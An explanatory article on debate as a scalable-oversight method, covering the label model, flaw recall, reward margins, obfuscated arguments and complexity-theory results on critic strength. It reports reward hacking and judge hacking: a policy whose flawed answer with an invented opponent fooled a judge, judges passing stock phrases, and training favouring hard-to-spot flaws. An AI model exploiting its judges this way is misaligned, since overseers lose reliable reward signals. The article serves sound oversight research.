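# Must AI debaters be as capable as the model they help train?

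## How does a debate produce a training label for another model?

Debate is a proposed way to train AI systems on tasks whose results their supervisors cannot reliably check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over an answer in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. A training program turns the judge's verdict into a number and uses it to adjust the model that wrote the answer, called the policy. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that know more or can do more than they do.

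The judge has only its own reading of the answer and the debaters' arguments to go on. If the debaters miss a flaw and the judge doesn't find it alone, the policy gets a reward for a wrong answer. This raises the question of how capable the debaters must be compared with the policy they help train.

### Learning from a judge's verdicts

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to the same question and each answer gets a score, which is its label. The training algorithm then changes the policy's weights (the numbers that determine what it writes) to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many questions. For a mathematics problem with a known result, a program can produce the label by comparing the answer with that result. A summary of a very long document or a piece of open-ended research has no answer key, so developers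 use a judge's verdict instead.

The policy then learns whatever the judge rewards. Random mistakes by the judge would make the labels noisy and slow learning without favouring any particular kind of wrong answer, but real judges make systematic mistakes. A judge that tends to pass confident-sounding answers will, over many updates, train the policy to sound confident. Winning verdicts by exploiting the judge's errors is called judge hacking. A judge weaker than the policy is especially exposed to it, because the policy can write answers whose mistakes the judge can't spot. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that a false accept (approving a flawed answer) does more harm than a false rejection, because it rewards flawed reasoning, while a false rejection only withholds a reward that a good answer deserved.

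The effect can appear without any training. Best-of-n means drawing n outputs from a model and keeping the one that scores highest. Researchers use it as a stand-in for training because it takes less compute and also favours high-scoring outputs. In a pool of N answers ranked from worst (1) to best (N), best-of-n picks the answer with rank r with probability (r/N)ⁿ − ((r−1)/N)ⁿ. With 50 answers and n = 10, it picks the judge's top-ranked answer 18% of the time, against 2% for a single draw. The research group Arcadia Alignment applied this to answers by Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a weaker model as the only judge. On its coding problems, the selected answers scored higher with the judge but were correct less often as n rose. On a set of visual puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge's labels are sometimes good enough.

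*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript that shows an example of a bad label. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where the judge is a model.) The transcript comes from a policy trained at Google DeepMind against a smaller judge that read each answer without a critic. In the problem, nine letters, numbered in order of arrival, are placed one at a time on top of a secretary's pile during the day. The secretary types the top letter whenever there is time, and letter 8 is typed before lunch. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy answered 128, the number of subsets of letters 1 to 7 that could still be in the pile. Its solution assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch, but letter 9 may already be finished, or it may arrive later and be typed at any point in the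 order. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders, which gives a total of 704. The judge repeated the policy's steps and rated them as sound. The policy's answer also included an imagined opponent who looked for flaws and found none.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed putting a real opponent there. The authors, then at OpenAI, described a game with five rules:

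1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may be the same.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge, a person, reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its chance of winning.

The debating system trains through self-play, meaning it improves by playing against itself, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero did. Human judging is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a separate model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. Once trained, the debating system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without running the debate.

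OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018) rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds for a given judge and kind of question, a debater that opens with a falsehood will usually lose, and training pushes both debaters towards honest answers. In Go, for example, a novice shown one move by a champion program cannot tell whether it is any good. But the novice can ask a second copy of the program for the best reply, ask the first copy to respond to that, and continue until the game ends and the score can be counted. In an idealised mathematical version with perfect players, the judge can settle questions far harder than any it could check alone. Whether the claim holds for real systems is an empirical question, and the paper's plain-language summary acknowledges that self-play is not guaranteed to reach the best possible play and that people may turn out to be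 poor judges.

The proposal also assumes that the debaters are roughly matched in strength. If one is much stronger, it may tell lies the other cannot refute. Irving and colleagues consider a match easy to arrange by using the same weights for both debaters, but it is not obvious that identical weights make them evenly matched.

### One answer, from proposal to reward

Most recent experiments give the two debaters different roles. The proposer, often the policy itself, writes an answer and defends it, and the critic looks for flaws. Kenton and colleagues used this process in their experiments.

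The numbers x, y and z are positive, and the sums x/y + y/z + z/x and y/x + z/y + x/z add up to 8. What is the smallest possible product of the two sums?

The proposer called the first sum E, which makes the product E(8 − E), and looked for the smallest possible E. The three ratios in the first sum are the roots of a cubic equation. A cubic with three real roots must have a derivative with real roots, so E must be at least about 3.62. The proposer took 3.62 as the minimum and got a product of about 15.86.

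The critic, limited to 100 words, correctly replied that when E equals that bound the cubic has only one real root, so no positive x, y and z can produce that value. The proposer had found a bound that E must satisfy and assumed that E could reach it. The true minimum is 22√11 − 57, about 15.97, so the proposer's answer was off by less than 1%, an error too small for a quick plausibility check to catch.

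The judge then read the question, the solution and the critique. In its written reasoning, it tried several ways to find the correct minimum, but none worked. Once the critic had told it where to look, though, it could still confirm that 3.62 could not be reached, which was enough to correctly reject the answer.

Kenton and colleagues turn verdicts into rewards by sampling the judge eight times on the same debate. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the remainder. If 6 of the 8 votes favour the proposer, it earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25, even if the proposer's answer is wrong. The researchers use the answer key only to measure how training is going, not to set rewards.

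A single score is of little use for training, because the model learns from whether an answer did better or worse than the alternatives. The training program therefore picks one turn of the debate, samples several versions of it from the same starting point, continues the debate from each one to a verdict, and updates the model on that turn only. Updates on solutions train the policy to write solutions that survive the debate, and updates on critiques train the critic to raise objections that win, while the judge's weights stay fixed.

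### Three arrangements

Who gets updated makes a large difference to whether the policy can outgrow its critic.

In the first arrangement, one model plays both proposer and critic. Kenton and colleagues train this way, using examples of both roles in each batch to update the same weights. The policy cannot surpass the critic in general knowledge, because whatever the weights learn about algebra, for example, is available in both roles. The model may still improve faster at one role than the other, since writing answers whose flaws are hard to see and finding those flaws are different tasks. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both sides become honest and forget how to expose lies for lack of practice, until one starts lying again and wins. Training for one role may also interfere with the other.

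The second arrangement keeps two separate models and trains both. (Researchers use "co-training" for any setup where policy and critic improve together, whether in one set of weights or two.) Here the policy can become more capable than its critic if the critic is smaller, learns more slowly, or gets fewer updates. A small lead can also grow, because a critic learns from the difference between critiques that win and critiques that lose, and if it has fallen so far behind that nearly all of them lose, it has little difference left to learn from. Separate models take twice the memory, but they allow the critic to come from a different base model (the pretrained model that developers train further to make a policy or a debater) and perhaps make different mistakes.

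In the third arrangement, fixed debaters label the answers of a separate policy. A critic whose weights stay the same while the policy trains is called a frozen critic. This arrangement takes the least compute and is the easiest to keep stable, but there is no limit to how far the policy can surpass the critic, because the critic can't adapt to what the policy learns. The developer can only choose a critic that starts well ahead of the policy, then stop using it or replace it before the policy catches up. This isn't possible when the policy is already the strongest model available.

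Best-of-n sampling can imitate the last two arrangements without training anything. Arcadia Alignment draws 50 solutions to a question and 50 critiques of each solution, and has the judge score every pair. Choosing the highest-scoring solution from a larger sample simulates more training of the policy. Choosing the critique that produces the lowest score from a larger sample simulates more training of the critic, while using critiques without selection simulates a frozen critic. The amount of selection can be set separately for solutions and critiques, which is difficult in a real training run. Because the method treats each question separately, it cannot show a policy learning a trick on one question and using it on the others.

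### What "capable" means here

Asking whether a critic is "as capable as" the policy runs together at least four abilities.

Elasky and colleagues measure solving ability as the share of problems a model gets right on its own. On a set of hard visual puzzles, one of their debaters, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%, and the smaller model that judged it solved 12.5%.

Checking means judging whether someone else's answer is right. Elasky and colleagues score this separately, using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and wrong answers, so a model that approves everything scores badly. Checking can be much easier than solving, since one input on which a program fails proves the program wrong, but a good solver may still check answers poorly. A critic must also find the specific flaw in a wrong answer, so the useful measure is its flaw recall, the share of the flawed answers the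 policy actually writes in which the critic finds a real flaw.

The critic then has to explain the flaw to a reader who knows less. Kenton and colleagues separated explaining from checking by training a critic on a fixed set of solutions, with rewards based on an answer key. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when it was rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, but progressed slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too noisy to learn from or too hard to change, but did not establish which.

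Persuading means swaying the judge, whether or not the solution has a flaw. In another debate, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over a special case, which the solution had handled properly. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection. A more persuasive critic might have won, and it would have received the same reward as for a true objection. Extra persuasive skill can therefore make the labels worse, so a "stronger" debater is not automatically a better one.

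With those abilities separated, two gaps matter for everything that follows.

Capability parity between the critic and the policy here means that the critic is at least as good at finding flaws in the policy's answers as the policy is at producing answers whose flaws are hard to find. Equal scores on a mathematics exam do not establish this. If some kind of flaw regularly gets past the critic and the judge, training will favour answers that contain it, even if the policy does not intend to hide anything.

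The second gap is between the critic and the judge. A critic that finds only flaws the judge would have caught alone doesn't improve the label, even if it is as capable as the policy. A critic much more capable than the judge but less capable than the policy improves many labels, though some flaws in the policy's answers still go undetected. Both gaps change during training. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the judge could solve about 66% of the problems by itself, and the policy started slightly below that before overtaking it. The critic shared the policy's weights, so at the outset it was no better than the judge at solving the problems.

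To test whether a critic helps, experimenters compare debate with two simpler set-ups. In the judge-alone baseline, the judge reads the answer and gives a verdict without hearing any arguments. In consultancy, one debater, the consultant, argues for the answer and nobody opposes it. Some older versions of consultancy assigned the consultant a position, so it could have to defend an answer it would not have given, which made the baseline look artificially bad. Elasky and colleagues let the consultant argue for its own answer, so the main difference from debate is that there is no critic.

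## What happens to the label when the debaters miss a flaw?

A flawed answer earns a low reward when the critic finds the flaw, states it in the debate and convinces the judge. If any of those steps fails, the judge will wrongly accept the answer unless their own reading reveals the flaw.

Elasky and colleagues include debates that went wrong at different steps. In a maths problem about giving candy to 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which is not the official answer. The critic checked the arithmetic and endorsed the result without testing whether the proposer had read the problem correctly. In a programming problem, the proposer's code printed 4 for an input of 0, where the right output is 1. The critic identified the failing input but wrongly claimed that the program would print 0. The judge then drew up a table of test cases in which it wrongly assumed the code had a special rule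 for zero, and approved the code with a stated confidence of 0.99.

### From flaw recall to reward margin

Four rates are enough for a simple model of the label:

- f is flaw recall, counting only flaws that the critic also states. A critic that finds the flaw in 80% of flawed answers, but explains it to the judge in only three quarters of those cases, has f = 0.6.
- a is the share of flawed answers that the judge accepts even though the critic exposed the flaw.
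- b is the share that the judge accepts when the critic missed the flaw.
- c is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts.

Flawed answers then pass at the rate

q = fa + (1 − f)b

and the reward margin is c − q. When the reward is a share of several votes, the same letters stand for average shares.

The table compares four situations for a hypothetical judge with a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.9, and a policy that writes 1,000 answers.

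| Situation | Correct answers | f | q | Reward margin | Accepted | Flawed among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 600 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 740 | 200 (27%) |
| With a critic | 600 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 644 | 104 (16%) |
| Better policy, same recall | 700 | 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 708 | 78 (11%) |
| Better policy, lower recall | 700 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 756 | 126 (17%) |

If the policy improves and the critic still catches the same share of flaws, the labels get cleaner. But if the policy's remaining flaws are harder to find and f drops to 0.2, 17% of the accepted answers are flawed, so the labels are no cleaner than they were for the weaker policy.

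The margin matters because training compares answers with each other. In the second row the average reward is 0.644. Correct answers earn 0.256 more than that and flawed ones 0.384 less, and both distances shrink in proportion to the margin. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what this does over many updates. If p is the share of flawed answers to a question, it changes at the rate

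dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate, σ is the spread of the rewards and J is the acceptance rate of correct answers minus that of flawed ones. J is therefore the reward margin. While it is positive, flawed answers die out, and a small margin only makes this slower. If it is negative, flawed answers take over. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by deliberately corrupting the rewards of a small model learning to write Python. Its accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when J was below it.

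But labels with the same margin are not always equally good. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the model in that experiment reached a final score of 20.8 with clean rewards. At a margin of 0.3, it reached 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false accepts.

### Falling back to the judge alone

As f falls towards zero, q rises towards b, and the margin returns to 0.40, the judge's margin without a critic. A critic too weak to find any of the policy's flaws would then waste compute but do no harm. This assumes that a critic with nothing true to report doesn't change the judge's verdict.

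Critics also object to correct answers. Suppose the critic attacks 30% of correct answers and the judge accepts only half of those. Then c, the acceptance rate for correct answers, falls from 0.9 to 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. The margin is 0.52 with f = 0.6, which is better than the judge alone, and 0.36 with f = 0.2, which is worse. More generally, exposing real flaws adds f(b − a) to the margin, and objecting to correct answers subtracts the share attacked times the resulting drop in acceptance. Here b − a and the drop are both 0.4, so the critic helps only if the share of flawed answers it exposes is larger than the share of correct answers it attacks.

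Training can increase the rate of spurious objections, because a critic whose reward is whatever the proposer loses gains nothing by conceding. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic in their experiments to confirm correct solutions, but it went from conceding often early in training to rarely by the end.

A critic can also do harm by endorsing a flawed answer, if the judge then checks less carefully. Elasky and colleagues had a model review a sample of transcripts for signs that the judge had checked the answer itself. For one of their judges, gpt-oss-20B, the review found such signs in 67% of correct verdicts when the judge read only the answer, and in 16% when it also read the critic's opening statement. In the worked example, if an endorsement raises b from 0.5 to 0.6, a critic with f = 0.2 gives a margin of 0.40, the same as without a critic.

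### Which values are realistic?

Elasky and colleagues report how often their critics agreed and disagreed with correct and flawed answers. Calculated from those counts, the critics' disagreement rates across five pairs of models were 47% to 78% for flawed answers and 1% to 16% for correct ones. The first range is an upper bound on flaw recall (f), since a critic may reject a flawed answer for a bad reason.

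The judge's behavior can be estimated from the same tables. When Qwen3.5-35B judged programs by the larger Qwen3.5-122B without reading an argument, it accepted about 64% of the flawed programs and 94% of the correct ones, a margin of about 0.29. After reading the critic's opening statement, it accepted about 30% of the flawed programs and 95% of the correct ones, and the margin rose to about 0.66. The critic had disagreed with 73% of the flawed programs. If the judge accepted the flawed programs that the critic missed at its usual rate of 64%, a is about 0.17. If it accepted all of them, a is about 0.04. The value of 0.1 in the worked example lies between these estimates.

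The value of b is harder to estimate because it applies only to the flaws that the critic missed, which are probably harder for the judge to spot as well. Suppose a judge working alone accepts half of all flawed answers, but accepts 30% of those whose flaws the critic would find and 80% of the rest. With f = 0.6 and a = 0.1, the margin is 0.52 using b = 0.8, compared with 0.64 using b = 0.5. Estimating b from the judge's overall error rate therefore makes debate look better than it is. The problem gets worse if the critic and judge have similar blind spots.

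A critic can object to many flawed programs without helping the judge. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic disagreed with 47% of flawed programs, but the judge accepted about 46% of flawed programs after reading the critic and 40% without it. With the critic, the margin fell from about 0.54 to 0.49, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

Some judges are much worse than any of these. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a language model misjudged 249 of 500 answers to maths problems, accepting 168 wrong ones and rejecting 81 right ones. Those counts put its reward margin below 0.04, whatever the share of correct answers was. Other judges lean towards rejecting. Gupta and Joshi cite AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores maths solutions, which accepted only 2.0% of artificially corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.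 Its margin was 0.59, and nearly all of its errors were rejections of correct answers, which are less harmful.

### Why recall falls as the policy trains

The margin is well above zero even in the last row of the table, so by the equation above flawed answers should still disappear. But the equation gives every flawed answer the same chance of passing. In practice, some kinds of flaw are more likely to pass than others, and training reinforces those kinds.

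Suppose 250 of the 400 flawed answers in the example have obvious flaws, which the critic exposes 90% of the time, and the other 150 have subtle flaws, which it exposes 10% of the time. Overall f is still 0.6, but answers with obvious flaws pass 14% of the time and answers with subtle flaws pass 46% of the time.

On questions the policy sometimes gets right, training favors correct answers because they pass 90% of the time. Say the policy learns to solve 100 more questions this way. On the other 300, every answer it samples is flawed, so training can only reinforce some flaws over others, and subtle flaws earn more than three times as much reward. If the policy drifts until about 262 of these answers have subtle flaws and 38 have obvious ones, f is 0.2 and the judge accepts 126 of them, as shown in the last row of the table. The critic is no worse than before, since it still exposes 90% of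 obvious flaws and 10% of subtle ones.

A more capable policy may also make subtler mistakes even without such selection. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models checked answers written by 15 models. The checkers accepted nearly all correct answers from any model, but they were much worse at rejecting wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. A weak model tends to contradict itself, while a strong one may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from the mistake, so nothing later in the answer looks wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models and only 17% of those from the strongest.

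These comparisons use different finished models, and a single policy may behave differently during training. Gupta and Joshi cite one training run in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. Among the criteria the policy newly got credit for, the share credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a stronger judge.

There is also evidence against the drift. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes training on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of false accepts did not grow in any of three families of runs, and it shrank in one. Doubling the length of training did not change this, although close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs. One possible reason is that it is harder for a policy to discover which cases a fixed set of tests leaves out than to adjust its wording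 to suit a judge. If so, the result is less reassuring for debate than for automatic tests.

How bad the drift can get depends on whether some kind of flaw passes more often than correct answers do. If it does, training favors that flaw even on questions the policy could have got right. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

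A critic can prevent this with quite low recall. Suppose a = 0.1 and c = 0.9 as before, and the judge accepts every answer with a certain kind of flaw unless the critic exposes it. Such answers pass more often than correct ones only if the critic exposes fewer than one in nine of them. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, accepted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average. Even a weak critic should notice that the answer is missing. A critic much less capable than the policy can therefore block crude exploits while doing little about subtle errors on questions the policy can't solve.

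### Measuring recall on the policy's current flaws

A developer who saved the first 400 flawed answers and retested the critic on them throughout training would measure f = 0.6 every time. But f is 0.2 on the answers the policy now writes, so the judge accepts 126 of the 300 flawed answers instead of the 78 the developer would expect. A test set of planted errors can give an even less accurate estimate of f, because those errors haven't been selected for being hard to find.

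The training reward doesn't reveal the problem because it still rises, from 0.644 to 0.756 in the example. If recall had stayed at 0.6, the reward would have reached only 0.708, so more than two fifths of the rise comes from flaws becoming harder to expose.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Without an answer key, experts would have to examine a fresh sample of answers, and they will miss some flaws too. Of the 300 flawed answers in the example, the critic exposes 60 and misses 240. If the experts find only 140 of those 240, they will estimate f as 60 out of 200, or 0.3, instead of the true 0.2.

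### What the model leaves out

The four rates treat every answer as either correct or flawed. But a research summary can be mostly right, and a judge may reasonably give it partial credit. What matters then is whether the reward falls as quality falls. Even in mathematics, whether an answer counts as correct depends on the standard. Elasky and colleagues describe a solution that had the right final number, although neither the proposer nor the critic had justified its key step. Accepting that solution is a false accept only if the standard covers the reasoning as well as the final answer.

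An answer may also contain several flaws, and the critic needs to expose only one. If it finds each flaw independently 20% of the time, it catches an answer with three flaws about 49% of the time. Training would then favour answers with one well-hidden mistake over answers with many, which lowers f again even though the critic's chance of finding any given flaw stays the same.

Finally, q weights all flaws equally. A program that misformats a date adds one false accept, the same as one that leaks passwords. If the critic is good at catching common, harmless bugs but poor at catching rare, serious ones, f and the reward margin can both look good while the most damaging answers still receive full reward.

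## In theory, how strong must the honest debater be?

A developer measures flaw recall for a particular critic and policy. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, provides another way to compare the two. Theorists limit what each debater can compute, then prove which one wins. In these proofs, the honest debater is the one arguing for the truth, which is the proposer when the policy's answer is right and the critic when it is wrong. The case where the critic is honest matters most for the label, because every false accept is a debate that an honest critic should have won.

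Most of the proofs rely on the distinction between polynomial and exponential time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. In exponential time, each extra symbol in the question can multiply the running time. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough measure of what a real computer can do.

### Two debaters without limits

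In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues gave the judge polynomial time and the debaters unlimited computation. They proved that with perfect play on both sides, a debate of polynomial length can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in Go with a cap on the number of moves. A judge working alone can settle only questions in P, the problems solvable in polynomial time. If one AI system supplies a solution and the judge checks it, the judge can settle questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find. One answer followed by one critique, a common format in recent experiments, reaches one level above NP.

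Their example of counting prime numbers shows what the debaters have to do. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below 16, and the proposer claims seven when the right number is six. The proposer must then split the range in half and give a count for each half, so it claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The upper half has only two (11 and 13), so the critic picks that half. The proposer splits again, the critic again picks the half with the wrong count, and after four choices the proposer is left claiming that 15 is prime. The judge has only added small numbers and checked whether 15 is prime.

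Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about numbers of up to 100 binary digits takes 100 rounds. But in every round the critic has to count the primes in each half itself to know which one contains the error, and the best known method for counting them takes time exponential in the number of digits. If the error is in a single place, a critic that guessed would have only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of following it to the end.

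The judge in this theorem can therefore be far weaker than the debaters, but the critic cannot be weaker than the proposer. The proof doesn't cover imperfect debaters, even evenly matched ones. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real learning algorithms to reach all of PSPACE.

### Equal debaters and a flaw that neither can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested a version of debate on physics problems, with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was wrong, but not which step was. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

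They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and no known method can find the factors efficiently. To argue that the number is prime, a dishonest debater can choose a value X and claim that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but working out which one would take real progress towards factoring the number. If the debate moves to either claim, the dishonest debater can split it again in the same way.

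The trick also works without number theory. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick any unrelated statement A that has about a 50% chance of being true, and claim both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of the two is false, the second if A is true and the first if A is false. Each claim can then be defended by another such pair, and the argument still contains exactly one false claim. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an opponent who can't tell which of the unrelated statements are true has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

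An honest argument can look much the same to the judge, because it may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest critic can insist that it contains an error without being able to say where. Inspecting a step is unlikely to help the judge, since it will be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to name one proves little. They could see no similar way to expose the physics arguments, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors.

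They conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of problems with polynomial-length proofs that a randomized checker can verify. MA is only slightly broader than NP, so splitting an argument into parts gains little over writing it out in full and having a model check every line.

Two copies of the same model can therefore be equally good at every task and still lack capability parity, because hiding a flaw takes less work than finding it. Barnes and Christiano also note that a debater may know an answer without being able to explain it. A physicist, for example, may be rightly confident in an answer because of long experience with similar problems, but unable to justify it in steps that a layperson could check. An honest debater in that position can lose despite having better judgement.

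### A modest critic against an unlimited proposer

One way to prevent hidden flaws is to make the proposer write out every step of its reasoning, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). The critic points to one step it disputes, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, little more than it takes to go through the argument once. The number of human judgements stays fixed however large T becomes. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power.

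The judge doesn't have to read the whole argument either. Under a rule called cross-examination, a debater can question a separate copy of its opponent that hasn't seen the rest of the debate. The opponent can't adjust an earlier statement to suit a later question, because the copy doesn't know why the question matters.

The result also covers problems where finding an answer is much harder than checking it. The proposer may put enormous effort into finding a plan, as long as it can justify the plan step by step, and the critic only needs to check the justification. The result therefore proves that a critic can be far worse than the policy at solving problems and still beat every false answer.

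The critic must still be able to predict what a careful person would say, which is demanding. The proofs treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer, and both debaters can consult it at every step. In a real training run, they would have to predict the oracle's answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that this may assume too much of the models, and leave open whether an approximately correct prediction would be enough.

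People also disagree with each other, so the paper includes a version in which the oracle's answers are random. In its example, a model reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. The proposer excludes one study and estimates that three quarters of human raters would consider its method flawed. If the critic disputes this, the judge polls raters and compares the result with the estimate. Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the proof assumes a limit, K, on how much the final result can shift when the raters' probabilities shift slightly. The number of human judgements needed grows with K² and does not depend on the length of the argument.

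The number of human answers needed can still be very large. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula gives about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, though the accompanying machine-checked proof uses different constants. With that many answers, correct claims win at least 60% of the time and false ones at most 40%, so the reward margin is at least 0.2. Repeating the debate can increase this margin.

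The bigger restriction is that someone must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In software, this would mean explaining why every piece of a large change works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that such an argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Because these arguments can be so long, debaters split claims and debate only one part, which brings back the obfuscation problem.

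### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the splitting but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The proposer (the "prover") breaks its claim into sub-claims, and the critic (the "estimator") estimates the probability that each is true. The proposer then chooses one sub-claim to continue with and states whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low. It earns a reward only if it gets the direction right, in proportion to the critic's error. In the final round, a human judgement replaces the critic's estimates.

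An obfuscated argument might have ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and the critic might give each a 10% chance of being false. If the proposer doesn't know which one is false either, it will probably choose a true one, where the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If it splits that claim into ten and hides the flaw again, the error shrinks to about one point. So the proposer gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument if it can't find the flaw itself.

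But this makes an honest proposer's task harder. Suppose a correct argument depends on all 100 of its steps. The critic can claim that exactly one step is wrong, without saying which, and give each step a 99% chance of being right. Its estimates imply that the conclusion is certainly false, but the proposer can show an error of only one percentage point on any single step. Honest proposers therefore need arguments that still hold if a few steps are wrong.

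The paper calls this property stability and measures it with a number ρ. If each sub-claim is reversed with probability at most ε, the conclusion must be reversed with probability at most ρε. The 100-step argument has ρ = 100. A conclusion that rests on broad agreement among many studies can have a ρ of 4 or less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical proofs, which usually need every step, with software, and using this kind of debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. If a true claim has no stable argument, the proposer can't prove it and the method errs towards rejecting it.

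The guarantee for the critic is also limited. For any strategy the proposer adopts, there is a critic that keeps the proposer's average reward close to the level its share of correct answers warrants. That critic calls the proposer's own model many times as a component, so it is never the weaker of the two. Its effort is "comparable" to the proposer's only in a theoretical sense that allows very large multiples. With five sub-claims per step, three levels of splitting, ρ = 2 and a guarantee that the proposer answers more than 90% of questions correctly, the bound on the critic's size is roughly a trillion calls to the proposer's model for each bit in the question, before a constant factor that the theorem leaves unspecified. A critic that learned to estimate well might need far fewer calls, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

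The result holds on average over a set of questions, so the critic may still fail on some of them. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 revision corrects the definition and the main proof.

### The 99 papers

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same stable problems. The proposer splits its claim into sub-claims and states an answer to each. If the critic shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors, the proposer loses at once. Otherwise, the critic picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate continues there. At the end, a person checks the remaining claim.

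Li and colleagues give an example in which an AI system doing social science research defends a modelling assumption. Everyone has agreed to accept the assumption if a majority of the published papers are sound and support it. If there are 99 papers, a majority is 50. The proposer claims that two thirds of them, 66, are sound and support the assumption. If there is in fact no such majority, at most 49 papers do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims are false. A critic that has no idea which papers are bad can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of finding a false claim. They round this down to one in four.

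If the proposer had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could overturn the majority, and checking one paper at random would find it only 2% of the time. The critic would have to go through all 50 to be sure of finding it. Instead, it objects that the argument is too sensitive and wins, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

| Papers claimed as support, out of 99 | Fewest false claims if there is no majority | Chance that one random check finds a false claim |
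|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 60 | 11 | 18% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The general measure behind the table is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the study of how many inputs an algorithm must read. Li and colleagues show that it equals ρ. For a majority vote, it is the number of claimed supporters divided by the smallest number that must be false to overturn the result. With 66 papers, that is 66/17, or about 3.9. With the limit set at 4, the proposer wins only if it can claim at least 66 papers, since 65 gives a value just above 4.

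For rules other than a simple majority, some sub-claims may matter more than others. The critic then solves an optimisation problem to find how often to check each one, so that its chance of picking a false claim is still at least 1/ρ.

A person may be unable to judge whether a paper is sound, so the proposer may have to split that claim too. If each claim splits into 99 more, a full check at depth d must cover 99ᵈ claims. The critic follows only one path, with at least a 1/4 chance at each level of continuing to a false claim, or at least 1/4ᵈ overall. The number of debates needed to catch a false answer reliably therefore grows like 4ᵈ instead of 99ᵈ.

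| Depth | Lowest chance of catching a false answer in one debate | Debates for a 95% chance | Claims in a full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 766 | 96,059,601 |

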